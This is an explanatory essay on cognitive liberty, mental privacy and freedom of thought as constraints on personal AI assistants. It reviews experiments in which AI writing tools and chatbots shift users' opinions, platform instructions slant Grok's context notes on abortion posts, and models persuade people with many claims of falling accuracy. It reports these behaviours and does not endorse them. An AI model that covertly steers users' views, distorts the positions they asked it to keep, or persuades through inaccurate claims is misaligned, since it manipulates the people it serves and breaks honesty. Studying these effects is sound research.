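# Cognitive liberty and mental privacy law as design constraints for personal AI

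## What cognitive liberty means and what it would ask of personal AI

Cognitive liberty is a proposed right to control one's own mental processes, including by using tools that change them. Lawyers and ethicists developed the idea in the early 2000s with mind-altering drugs and brain devices in mind. It is one of several rights over the mind, some of which are settled law and others proposals. In the last few years, several scholars have applied these rights to AI assistants because people now use them to write, plan and make decisions. The company that trains an assistant decides what it will refuse and recommend, and a second company may add its own instructions. If the rights extend to AI assistants, they might require those companies to keep their own values out of a tool that people use to think.

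### Where someone else's values can enter

Suppose a man asks his assistant to improve a short post he has drafted against a proposed gun-control law, without changing his opinion. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested a similar task in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They gave nine language models one-sentence arguments on contested topics, asked for a social media post based on each, and told the models to preserve the original's voice and meaning. When OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna wrote posts from arguments against gun control, an automatic classifier labelled about 21% of them as in favour. It labelled only 0.55% of the posts based on arguments in favour as against. The classifier makes mistakes (it labelled 83% of the human-written gun-control texts correctly), but random mistakes would produce flips in both directions.

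The man in the example is using a personal AI assistant, an AI system that one person uses regularly to write, decide, remember or act, often with a stored memory of that person. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) covers a narrower class, agents that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user. The definition here also includes a chatbot that only rewrites paragraphs. The developer is the company that trains the model. The platform is the company that offers the model inside a product and adds its own instructions, and it may also be the developer. Value-shaping is any choice by the developer or the platform that sets what the assistant favours, refuses or recommends. These choices enter at four places.

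A model picks up some of its leanings from the very large body of text it is trained on, whether or not anyone at the company wanted them. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies leaned in largely similar directions, and they suggest overlapping internet data as a possible reason.

Developers then train the model towards a written statement of conduct. Anthropic has published its statement, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues set out the values the company wants from its assistant Claude and write that the text directly shapes the model's behaviour. They discuss a request like the one above, noting that a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want changes to its content. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user can override,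 from defaults, which users can change. An earlier OpenAI announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, says the company aims to avoid "steering users with an agenda". These are statements of intention, and OpenAI concedes that training can teach a model behaviour that contradicts them.

A platform can also add its own instructions before the user's request. The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which the assistant Grok adds context to other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt the feature from X's published instructions and ran it on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-life and half pro-choice. Grok's context supported the post's side about 24 percentage points more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice posts (with so few posts, the plausible range is 9 to 38). They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Without the guideline to provide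 "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Developers differ in what they let platforms do here. Askell and colleagues let a business that builds on Claude switch off balanced treatment of controversial topics, for instance in a debate-practice product. They also tell Claude to assume that the user may not see the business's instructions. OpenAI promises never to use such instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but the promise does not cover products that other companies build on its models.

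The last place is the product around the model, above all its memory. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports how Grok answered a gun-control question in conversations about abortion. Grok answered with a bare "Yes" to free access to guns 35% of the time when the user had come across as strongly pro-life, 7% when the user had stated no identity, and never when the user was pro-choice. It usually hedged at first, then gave a direct answer when the user pressed for one. The audit's two judges often disagreed about how to score the gun-control answers, so the count of bare answers is probably more reliable than the scores. In the audit, the user's identity came from the conversation, but a stored memory could carry the same information into every later one. Radsch recounts in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's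 chief executive, has described an assistant that would hold every conversation, book and email of its owner's life.

### The rights and where they came from

Freedom of thought has the firmest standing in law. Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives it to everyone, together with freedom of conscience and religion, and Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights puts it into a binding treaty. States may limit how people act on a belief, but the UN Human Rights Committee accepts no limits on thought itself, as Ienca notes in *On Neurorights* (2021). Lawyers call this inner sphere the forum internum. Very few other rights are absolute in this way; one is the right not to be tortured.

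For a long time, freedom of thought was easy for governments to respect because nobody could reach into the mind directly. Brain imaging and new drugs made that less certain. In response, Richard Glen Boire, a lawyer, and Wrye Sententia, a neuroethicist, coined the term "cognitive liberty". In *Neuroethical Considerations* (2004), Sententia presented the new right as an update of freedom of thought for a world with technologies that can affect or monitor cognition. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz restated it in 2013 as a basic human right to alter one's own mental states with "neurotools" and to refuse to do so.

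Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, grouped cognitive liberty with three other rights: mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity, which protects a person's identity from alteration by others. In a companion article they introduced the word "neuroright", which refers to a proposed or enacted right that protects the brain and mind against misuse of neurotechnology. Later that year a group of 25 researchers around Rafael Yuste and Sara Goering made a similar case in *Nature*, for AI as well as brain devices. According to Ienca, their article turned a scholarly discussion into a campaign, and Chile was its first big success. *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection* lists the campaign's five rights, which also include mental privacy but differ in the other four: free will, personal identity, protection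 from bias, and fair access for everyone to technologies that enhance the mind.

Mental privacy is protection against others learning or inferring one's thoughts and feelings. Ienca and Andorno defined it for information that a device records from the brain. More recent definitions are broader. *Neurorights*, a comparison of law reforms in the global south, includes inference about mental states in its definition.

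Mental integrity is protection against others altering one's mental states without consent. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights already contains a right to it. Scholars disagree about whether a violation requires harm. Ienca and Andorno think it does, while the philosopher Andrea Lavazza counts any alteration without consent that aims to condition the person. The man with the gun-control post would have a much stronger claim under Lavazza's definition. If repeated edits of this kind softened his view, somebody would have altered his mind without his consent, but he would struggle to show that it harmed him.

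None of these authors began with chatbots, and it is disputed whether cognitive liberty applies to chatbots at all. Bublitz's wording ties the right to neurotools. Ienca reports that others prefer a definition that applies to any medium, including social media and online manipulation. Farahany, a Duke University law professor who wrote *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), also takes the broader view. Her paper *Cultivating cognitive liberty in the age of generative AI* (2023) argues that systems like GPT-4 can interfere with and manipulate people's mental experiences without any device near the head. *AI as IA* (2025) argues more cautiously that AI advisers that collect no brain data may raise no fundamentally new problem for privacy and cognitive liberty, but will probably make the existing problems worse.

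No human rights treaty names cognitive liberty as a separate right, and its supporters disagree about whether one should. Ienca worries that calling every desirable thing a human right weakens the term, a problem known as "rights inflation", and would by default derive new protections from existing rights. An advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council leans the same way, according to *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*. For now, anyone bringing an international claim about an AI assistant would have to base it on freedom of thought, privacy or another established right.

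Cognitive liberty includes both freedom from interference with one's mind and freedom to use tools that change it, and these can conflict. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) invoke cognitive liberty against restrictions on AI. They argue that companies and regulators use warnings, context resets and design defaults to discourage long and personal conversations with AI, and so treat users as unfit to interpret their own experience. One of their cases is OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users. They do not dispute that some users come to harm, but they argue that the institutions have not justified overriding the rest. The freedom to use such tools gives a religious woman a claim to an assistant with the values of her church. A rule that stopped developers from building one would protect her mind by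 taking away a tool she chose.

### The argument in steps

The boldest case for shielding personal technology from its makers comes from Danny O'Brien, a digital-rights activist who works at a foundation for the decentralised web. O'Brien, in *Terminal Values*, holds that a personal computer extends its owner's mind and must therefore be as free as thought inside the head, without "built-in police or backdoors or hidden ad men". He has advertising, surveillance, copyright locks and cloud storage in his sights, and mentions AI conversations only in passing. Carried over to assistants, the reasoning looks like this:

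1. Human rights law forbids certain interferences with a person's thought.
2. A personal AI assistant is a channel into its user's mind, a part of that mind, or a record of it.
3. Value-shaping by a developer or platform is an interference of the forbidden kind.
4. The rights in question bind companies as well as states.
5. Therefore developers and platforms must shield personal AI assistants from their own values.

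The conclusion needs all four premises, and every one of them can mean more than one thing.

Much depends on which right a user invokes. No purpose excuses a breach of freedom of thought. If a developer's model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer could not defend the refusal by arguing that it saves lives, and would have to show that refusing does not interfere with thought at all. Ienca and Andorno suggest that mental privacy, by contrast, is a relative right, which the state may limit for a serious purpose and in proportion, as when a court authorises a search. Freedom of thought would therefore give users the strongest protection, but courts also have the most reason to read it narrowly.

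The second premise describes an assistant in three ways, each with different legal implications. The first is as a channel into the mind. Newspapers, teachers and friends are channels too, and nobody thinks human rights law forbids them to hold opinions, so this description is useful only with a legal test that distinguishes forbidden influence from ordinary persuasion. The second description, as part of the mind, would support a much stronger claim. According to the extended mind thesis, tools outside the head can literally be part of a person's mind. If that is true of assistants, whoever alters the assistant alters the person. The third description, as a record, fits how many people use these systems. O'Brien says that his notes are his memory and his searches a way of talking to himself. But a record calls for privacy, and a company could keep the record perfectly secret while still building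 a political slant into the assistant's suggestions.

Human rights treaties are agreements between states, and Sententia wrote mainly about what the state may do to its citizens, but Ienca and Andorno also list corporations among those who might violate cognitive liberty. Radsch, who directs the Center for Journalism & Liberty, thinks corporate AI already threatens freedom of thought. She observes that no law requires an AI agent to act in its user's interest or generally prohibits mental interference. She proposes new legislation, including a duty of loyalty (a legal duty to put the user's interests before one's own). Such legislation would hardly be necessary if existing rights already bound companies in the way premise 4 requires.

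### Three possible conclusions

The remaining premise is that value-shaping is a forbidden interference. "Value-shaping" is broad enough to cover a refusal to help with a bomb, a habit of presenting both sides, and a quiet push towards gun control. The premise can be read in three ways, and each implies a different duty.

A full shield forbids all value-shaping, so a developer may not set any values in a personal assistant. A partial shield forbids only steering, which is value-shaping that moves users' opinions or choices in a direction they did not ask for. It still allows harm limits, the refusals and safeguards that a developer sets to prevent injury to the user or others. A disclosure rule allows a developer to steer users if it tells them how it is steering them.

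| What the company does | Full shield | Partial shield | Disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the assistant to refuse help with chemical weapons | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Makes the assistant favour gun control and tells users so | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Makes the assistant favour gun control and keeps quiet about it | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The full shield has the simplest rule but the most opponents. Gabriel and colleagues, most of them at Google, argue that an assistant must answer to the competing claims of users, developers and society. A tool that took its values from the user alone could not do this. Radsch doubts that a neutral AI system can exist at all, since data and training always reflect someone's perspective.

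A partial shield is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic say they already aim for, with a short list of fixed prohibitions and a general policy of leaving users' opinions alone. But a company can change its own policy, whereas a right would bind it. Someone would also have to decide which kinds of influence the right prohibits. Even Claude's default of giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics could count as steering when a user asked for only one side.

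The difficulty with a disclosure rule is deciding what counts as disclosure. X had published the instructions behind "Explain this post", so any user could have read them. But the guideline about mainstream narratives does not mention abortion, and it took an experiment with 78 posts to find out which way it slanted the explanations.

The edited gun-control post is a difficult case for all three. Value-shaping is defined as a choice, and the developer may not have made one. The test instructions asked the model to keep the writer's meaning, and the lean may have come from the training data. A developer that has never measured such a lean can say that it set no value and had nothing to disclose. That defence is much harder to make if the developer has seen the figures and releases the model unchanged.

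## How AI writing help changes what users say and believe

If an assistant alters the gun-control post and the man who wrote it publishes the edited version without changing his mind, the assistant has misrepresented him to his readers, but it is hard to call that an interference with thought. The rights over the mind protect what happens inside it, so the case for a shield depends on evidence that writing with AI changes what users believe as well as what they publish. Researchers have mostly studied the two effects in separate experiments, and they know a good deal more about the effect on text than about the effect on beliefs.

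### Biased suggestions and the writer's own opinion

The evidence on belief comes from experiments with autocomplete, which offers to finish a sentence while the user is typing it. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that he had biased for or against social media. These participants were twice as likely as people writing alone to produce a paragraph that matched the assistant's bias, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

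*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their plans before collecting the data. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another got suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. The suggestions, each about 24 words long, appeared as people typed, and pressing the tab key inserted them. A third group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list and then wrote without help. Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise its purpose.

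People who had used the biased autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who had written alone. That is about half the step from "not sure" to the next answer up, which is a sizeable effect for one short essay.

The fixed list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete. If the autocomplete had worked only by giving people new information, the list should have done about as well. The same arguments seem to have been more persuasive when they appeared as a continuation of the user's own sentence. This difference matters for the rights argument because a list is ordinary persuasion, much like a newspaper.

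In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance so that they could measure how each person's views changed. Each participant wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The AI, this time GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the AI proposed that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Participants who wrote with the AI again moved towards its position, while the views of those who wrote without it did not change.

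About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The researchers therefore warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others straight afterwards, but neither group's views shifted any less. Mor Naaman, who led the research at Cornell University, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that they had told people to be careful "and nothing helped".

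In this experiment, knowing about the bias did not protect people who used the tool anyway, which weakens the case for a disclosure rule. A label might still help people choose a different assistant. According to Dolan, Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better next to each biased suggestion, which her team has not tried.

It is less clear why the shift happens, but Williams-Ceci mentions three possible explanations from older psychology. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written, infer their opinion from it, or find the AI's arguments easier to recall when they take the survey. If any of these were the cause, the effect should be larger for people who put the AI's words into their essays. Yet roughly 30% of the autocomplete users in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This result calls for some caution because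 these people chose to refuse the suggestions and may have differed from the others to begin with.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer an explanation that covers the people who refused. They interviewed 19 people just after a writing session, while replaying it on screen, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The suggestions typically appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had worked out what to say. Writers then spent their effort judging the AI's idea instead of finding their own. Topics the AI had raised were much more likely to turn up in the essay, even after the researchers allowed for text that the writer had directly accepted. The writers felt in full control throughout because they could always change the final text. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to AI, so that "the seed [of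 the idea] is mine".

Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on all of these studies, so a replication by an unconnected group would be very useful. The experiments measured opinions soon after a single session. Nobody knows whether the half-point shift fades within a week or grows over a year of daily use. This matters for personal assistants, which people use for years.

### What ordinary models do to a text

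The researchers deliberately biased those assistants. Users of ordinary products will want to know what happens without deliberate bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues, whose gun-control figures opened this discussion, tested this by asking models to improve people's Twitter posts, again with an instruction to keep the writer's voice and meaning.

The researchers used five classifiers to score each post before and after the edit, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each classifier turned the post into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the average for human posts on either side of the issue. The final score was an average of the five, with more weight on the more accurate classifiers. The bias of an edit was the score after it minus the score before it. The researchers then estimated the average bias for each model and topic. They left out posts that had switched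 sides, reasoning that a user would probably refuse to publish those, so the averages cover only edits that made an opinion stronger or weaker.

When Google's gemma-3-12b-it, a small model that anyone can download, edited posts on six Twitter topics, it shifted them against atheism and in favour of the other five, including both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Some of this shift may therefore reflect a general tendency to write approvingly rather than a political lean. The posts that switched sides help distinguish these explanations. On Trump, about 8% switched in each direction. On feminism, classifiers labelled 61% of anti-feminist posts as pro-feminist after editing, but only 0.4% of pro-feminist posts as anti-feminist. OpenAI's newer gpt-5.6-luna had a smaller imbalance on feminism, at 19% and 0.9%. Across models, edits also tended to favour marijuana legalisation and oppose the death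 penalty, according to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*.

The exact figures may be off because polishing a post removes insults. If the hostile posts in the data are ruder than the friendly ones, a classifier could score politeness as agreement. Tsirtsis and colleagues partly checked this by telling the gemma model to hold conservative or liberal views. The measured bias moved in the expected direction, and on abortion it weakened and then reversed as the instructions became more conservative. The scores therefore respond to political content, but they could still include a constant error from politeness. Some edits clearly reversed the writer's position. In one case, the model failed to detect the sarcasm in a post that mocked the alarm over ice cracking in summer and included a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The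 edited version cited new research on thinning Arctic ice and ended with a hashtag for climate action.

A model's stated opinions only partly predict these leans. The researchers had each model complete a statement of belief on every topic, scored the answers in the same way, and compared them with the bias in its edits. The correlation was .41, so stated opinions account for about a sixth of the variation in editing bias. The models spoke well of atheism when asked, for example, but their edits shifted posts against it. A developer that audits its model with an opinion questionnaire could therefore miss bias in the model's editing.

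In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) looked at the strength of opinions as well as their direction. They gave a model one of 112 debate propositions and one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked for an argument. A second copy of the model then read the argument and picked the position it expressed. Random guessing would match the assigned position 20% of the time. None of the nine models reached 70% with the standard instructions.

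In seven of the nine models, the most common error was making moderate views sound extreme. When GPT-5.4 argued for "agree", the second copy identified that position only 15% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for "agree strongly". Complete reversals were rare for this model, at about 2% overall. Telling it to double-check and giving it more computation before answering worked best, raising its overall score from 59% to 78%.

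Some of this error comes from the AI reader rather than the AI writer. Nine people labelled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on whether humanity should abandon AI. In the arguments written for plain "disagree", most of them did not see the exaggeration that the AI reader saw. But they confirmed a worse fault, which was that all 20 arguments meant to agree with abandoning AI came across as disagreeing. The test covered only one proposition, and an unusual one for an AI to argue, so it is weak evidence of how often such reversals happen elsewhere.

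Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite effect in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. About half of the 55 let it write much of the essay. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without AI. The other half used it lightly, for information or advice, and wrote essays much like those of people without AI. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else.

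The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the researchers assigned access at random, but people chose how much to use it, and someone with no strong view about money may be more inclined to let AI write the essay. The results probably don't conflict with those of Liu and colleagues. A model tends to write a balanced essay when given an open question and an overstated one when given a position to defend, and both misrepresent a user with moderate opinions.

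A second part of the study avoids the problem of self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and asked three models to revise them. The models changed the meaning much more than the students' own revisions had, and they shifted different essays towards support for the cars, even when asked only to correct the grammar. However, the models were also given an expert's comments on each essay, which may have led to bigger changes. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. When asked to correct the grammar, Anthropic's Claude Haiku changed the reason to the *drawbacks* not outweighing the *benefits*, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

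Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested whether users catch these changes before they publish. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals, and Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek produced another version from the writer's paragraph, notes or numerical rating. The writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. Other people rated both versions without knowing who or what had written them. The AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales.

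Most writers had said they did not want AI to make their politics look more extreme. But about half of those who preferred the AI version said they did so because it expressed their opinion better than they had. The AI may have found better words for what they already thought, or it may have nudged their views so that the stronger version now felt right. The study does not show which happened, but the second would be the kind of change that mental integrity is supposed to cover.

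Peer reviews from a large AI conference suggest that people may not take more care when their reputation is at stake. The conference prohibited reviewers from using AI to generate reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues chose papers that had received one review by a person and one that a detection tool classed as AI-generated. The reviews classed as AI-generated gave scores a full point higher on average.

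Nobody has yet tested whether an ordinary product, without a planted bias, changes its users' own beliefs. Tsirtsis, Liu, Abdulhai and Röttger and their colleagues all measured text or how it comes across. Ordinary models may well change minds, since their output is biased and the autocomplete experiments found that biased suggestions change minds. But the size of the effect could be very different. Most ordinary biases are weaker than those Williams-Ceci and colleagues built in. Also, a user who asks for a finished post to be polished has already worked out what to say, whereas autocomplete interrupts that process. It would not be hard to design an experiment that gives people an unmodified assistant for a few months and compares their opinions with those of people who went without one.

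### How a small lean could spread

Naaman told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". Neither of his team's experiments measured votes, but an effect too small to matter for one user could matter across millions. It could also grow as users read one another's writing. Tsirtsis and colleagues modeled this mathematically, starting from an established model by the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen.

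In the original model, everyone has a starting opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, people form a new opinion by mixing their starting opinion with what their contacts express:

new opinion = λ × own starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of contacts' posts

The symbol λ (lambda) is stubbornness, the weight that people give to where they started. The average counts some contacts more than others, depending on their influence. Tsirtsis and colleagues then put an AI editor between the writer and the reader:

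opinion in the post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here m is the share of the writer's opinion that remains after the edit, and ν (nu) is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it would leave unchanged. The AI pulls every other opinion towards ν, and the pull is stronger when m is small.

If the AI edited everyone's starting opinion just once, the average would move by (1 − m) × (ν − average starting opinion). This is the one-off bias. The lasting shift, once opinions have settled, is the one-off bias multiplied by

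(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose that people give their starting opinion a weight of 0.3, that 0.8 of each opinion survives the edit, that the AI's neutral point is 0.7, and that the average person starts at 0.45, slightly against the proposal. The one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The multiplier is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6. The lasting shift is therefore about 0.08, and the average settles at 0.53, slightly in favour.

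The extra movement comes from repeated rounds of reading and editing. In the first round, the average goes from 0.45 to 0.485 because people have read posts that the AI has edited. They then write new posts from their changed opinions, the AI edits those too, and the next average is about 0.505. Each step is 56% the size of the previous one, so the process slows down and stops. It stops sooner when people are more stubborn. The multiplier is greater than 1 only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which is impossible when people give their starting opinion at least half the weight.

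The formula depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and has the AI edit every post, that nobody sways others more than others sway them overall, that the edit is linear, and that no news arrives from outside. To relax some of these assumptions, the researchers ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, where 60% of users had their posts edited according to the pattern measured for the gemma model on abortion. The lasting shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, depending on how stubborn the users were and how opinions started out.

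That figure is the maximum across many settings, and the researchers generated the users' opinions and stubbornness at random because they had no data on them. In the simple formula, the multiplier reaches 8.9 only if people give their own starting opinion a weight of about a tenth or less. The simulations need not match the formula, but the comparison suggests that the highest multipliers occur in very impressionable populations. The shift itself was largest where opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side.

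One link in the chain, the effect on readers, has some direct support. Röttger and colleagues had nearly 8,000 people read paragraphs from their main study, and the AI versions moved readers 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the human versions did. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had distorted the writer most and was not significant where it had distorted little. The model assumes that an edited post influences readers but not the person who posts it. The autocomplete experiments suggest that writers' views can shift too, and leaving this out would counteract the model's more generous assumptions.

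### Deliberate design and unintended bias

If an assistant's lean does change users' minds, it matters legally who caused the lean and whether they could have prevented it. In the autocomplete experiments, the researchers chose the side and told the AI to argue for it. By contrast, there is no sign that anyone at Google chose the Gemma model's lean on feminism. The "Explain this post" feature on X falls somewhere between these two cases.

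Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the feature five times on each of their 78 abortion posts and got three statements each time, for a total of 1,170. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged which side each statement supported. Of Grok's statements on pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. On pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it. Adding the guideline about mainstream narratives to X's other three widened the gap in support by about 20 percentage points, with a plausible range of 11 to 28. The other guidelines had less one-sided effects. A guideline to include only relevant context made Grok's statements more neutral, and one to cite scientific studies made them less neutral.

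Every version of the test used the same posts, so differences between pro-life and pro-choice writers cannot explain the guideline's effect. However, the audit covered only posts from 2016 on one topic. The researchers measured which side the statements supported, but did not check whether the statements were true or whether reading them changed anyone's mind.

X wrote the guideline deliberately, but that does not prove it wanted a pro-life lean. Whoever wrote it may have had other "mainstream narratives" in mind and never tested the instruction on abortion. Intent is hard for an outsider to prove, so a right that protected users only against intended steering would be easy to evade. It is easier to show that X controls the lean, because X could remove the guideline in a minute and the experiment shows roughly what would happen if it did. Tsirtsis and colleagues believe EU law currently probably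 permits the lean, whether or not X intended it.

A lean that a model picks up in training is much harder to remove. The models in these studies already had instructions to preserve the user's meaning. Röttger and colleagues tried a longer, 113-word instruction to keep the writer's position intact, but it made no significant difference. When they instead generated several versions of each paragraph and used a separately trained model to pick the one closest to the writer's position, the exaggeration fell by 55%. This also made the writers sound less confident and less clear, and the share of writers who preferred the AI's paragraph to their own fell from 59% to 49%.

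A developer that knows about this method can no longer say that the lean is beyond its control. But Röttger and colleagues expect developers to have little incentive to correct it as long as users prefer the distorted text. A legal duty could supply that incentive, though it would make companies offer writing help that users like less.

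## How AI conversation changes beliefs, and whether warnings help

Users may not notice that an assistant is promoting a view when it rewrites a post or finishes a sentence. In a conversation, the argument is explicit. Someone who asks a chatbot about rent control and gets an argument against it can ask for evidence, object or change the subject, much as in ordinary persuasion. If people can defend themselves once they know what a chatbot is meant to do, a disclosure rule might be all the protection they need. Researchers have tested this quite directly over the past year, with mixed results.

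### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In about 91,000 conversations, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model which side to argue and asked participants to rate their agreement with that side on a 100-point scale before and after. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved participants about 9 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no such conversation.

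Participants who could reply to the model in a conversation were persuaded more than those who read a 200-word message written by the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5.

Personal information made surprisingly little difference to how persuasive the models were. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also facts such as age and party. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. An assistant with years of stored conversations would have far more information about its user, so the result is only weak evidence that memory adds little persuasive power.

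Training mattered much more. Hackenburg and colleagues used tens of thousands of earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift the listener. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the highest-scoring one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. The largest gain from training of this kind was 51%. Ordinary updates can have a similar effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points after OpenAI changed the training. A developer could therefore make its assistant considerably more persuasive without intending to.

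The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more effective than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values was less effective than that basic instruction. Across the instructions, people changed their views more when the model made a greater number of checkable claims.

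Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Making false claims does not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model that the researchers told to make things up was no more convincing. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of good ones, but the study did not test this.

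After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The participants were paid to start their conversations, and in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) add that the effect outside the laboratory may depend on whether people are willing to have long political conversations with a machine.

### How well users can answer back

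A second set of experiments suggests why the chance to reply helps so little. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The AI moved people 4.6 points further, even though the debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Among people who initially opposed the policy under discussion, 48% supported it after talking to the AI.

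The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a debater's length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 and its advantage disappeared. The slower pace also gave people more time to think, so the experiment does not show how much of the change came from fewer claims and how much from the extra time to question them.

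People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Users can challenge anything an assistant says, but checking 37 claims in a quarter of an hour is impractical, and they do not seem to know which ones to check.

However, the effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. One conversation therefore has a small lasting effect. But a personal assistant could return to the same subject every week, and no study has yet measured the effect of that repetition.

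### Telling users what the AI is trying to do

The effect of a disclosure rule depends heavily on what must be disclosed. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide that aim. Participants who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the policy, and those who saw a prominent label saying they were talking to an AI moved 13.1 points. A third group was also told that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it would not admit to this. That group moved 6.3 points.

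The label had no effect, probably because at least 98% of people in every group already knew that they were talking to an AI. Yet EU law has required chatbot providers to give this notice since August 2026. The fuller notice worked much better, but people who had read the chatbot's instructions still changed their beliefs half as much as everyone else. Some of them may have weighed the arguments and found them good, so the remaining change is not necessarily a failure of the notice.

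A much vaguer warning can also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side. The warning cut belief change by about 48%, though this was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. It did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the AI would take made no significant difference.

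This is encouraging for a disclosure rule because a general warning is easy to add and does not require the developer to know which way its model leans. But in both experiments the AI really was trying to persuade people. If every assistant always carried the same warning, users might stop reading it.

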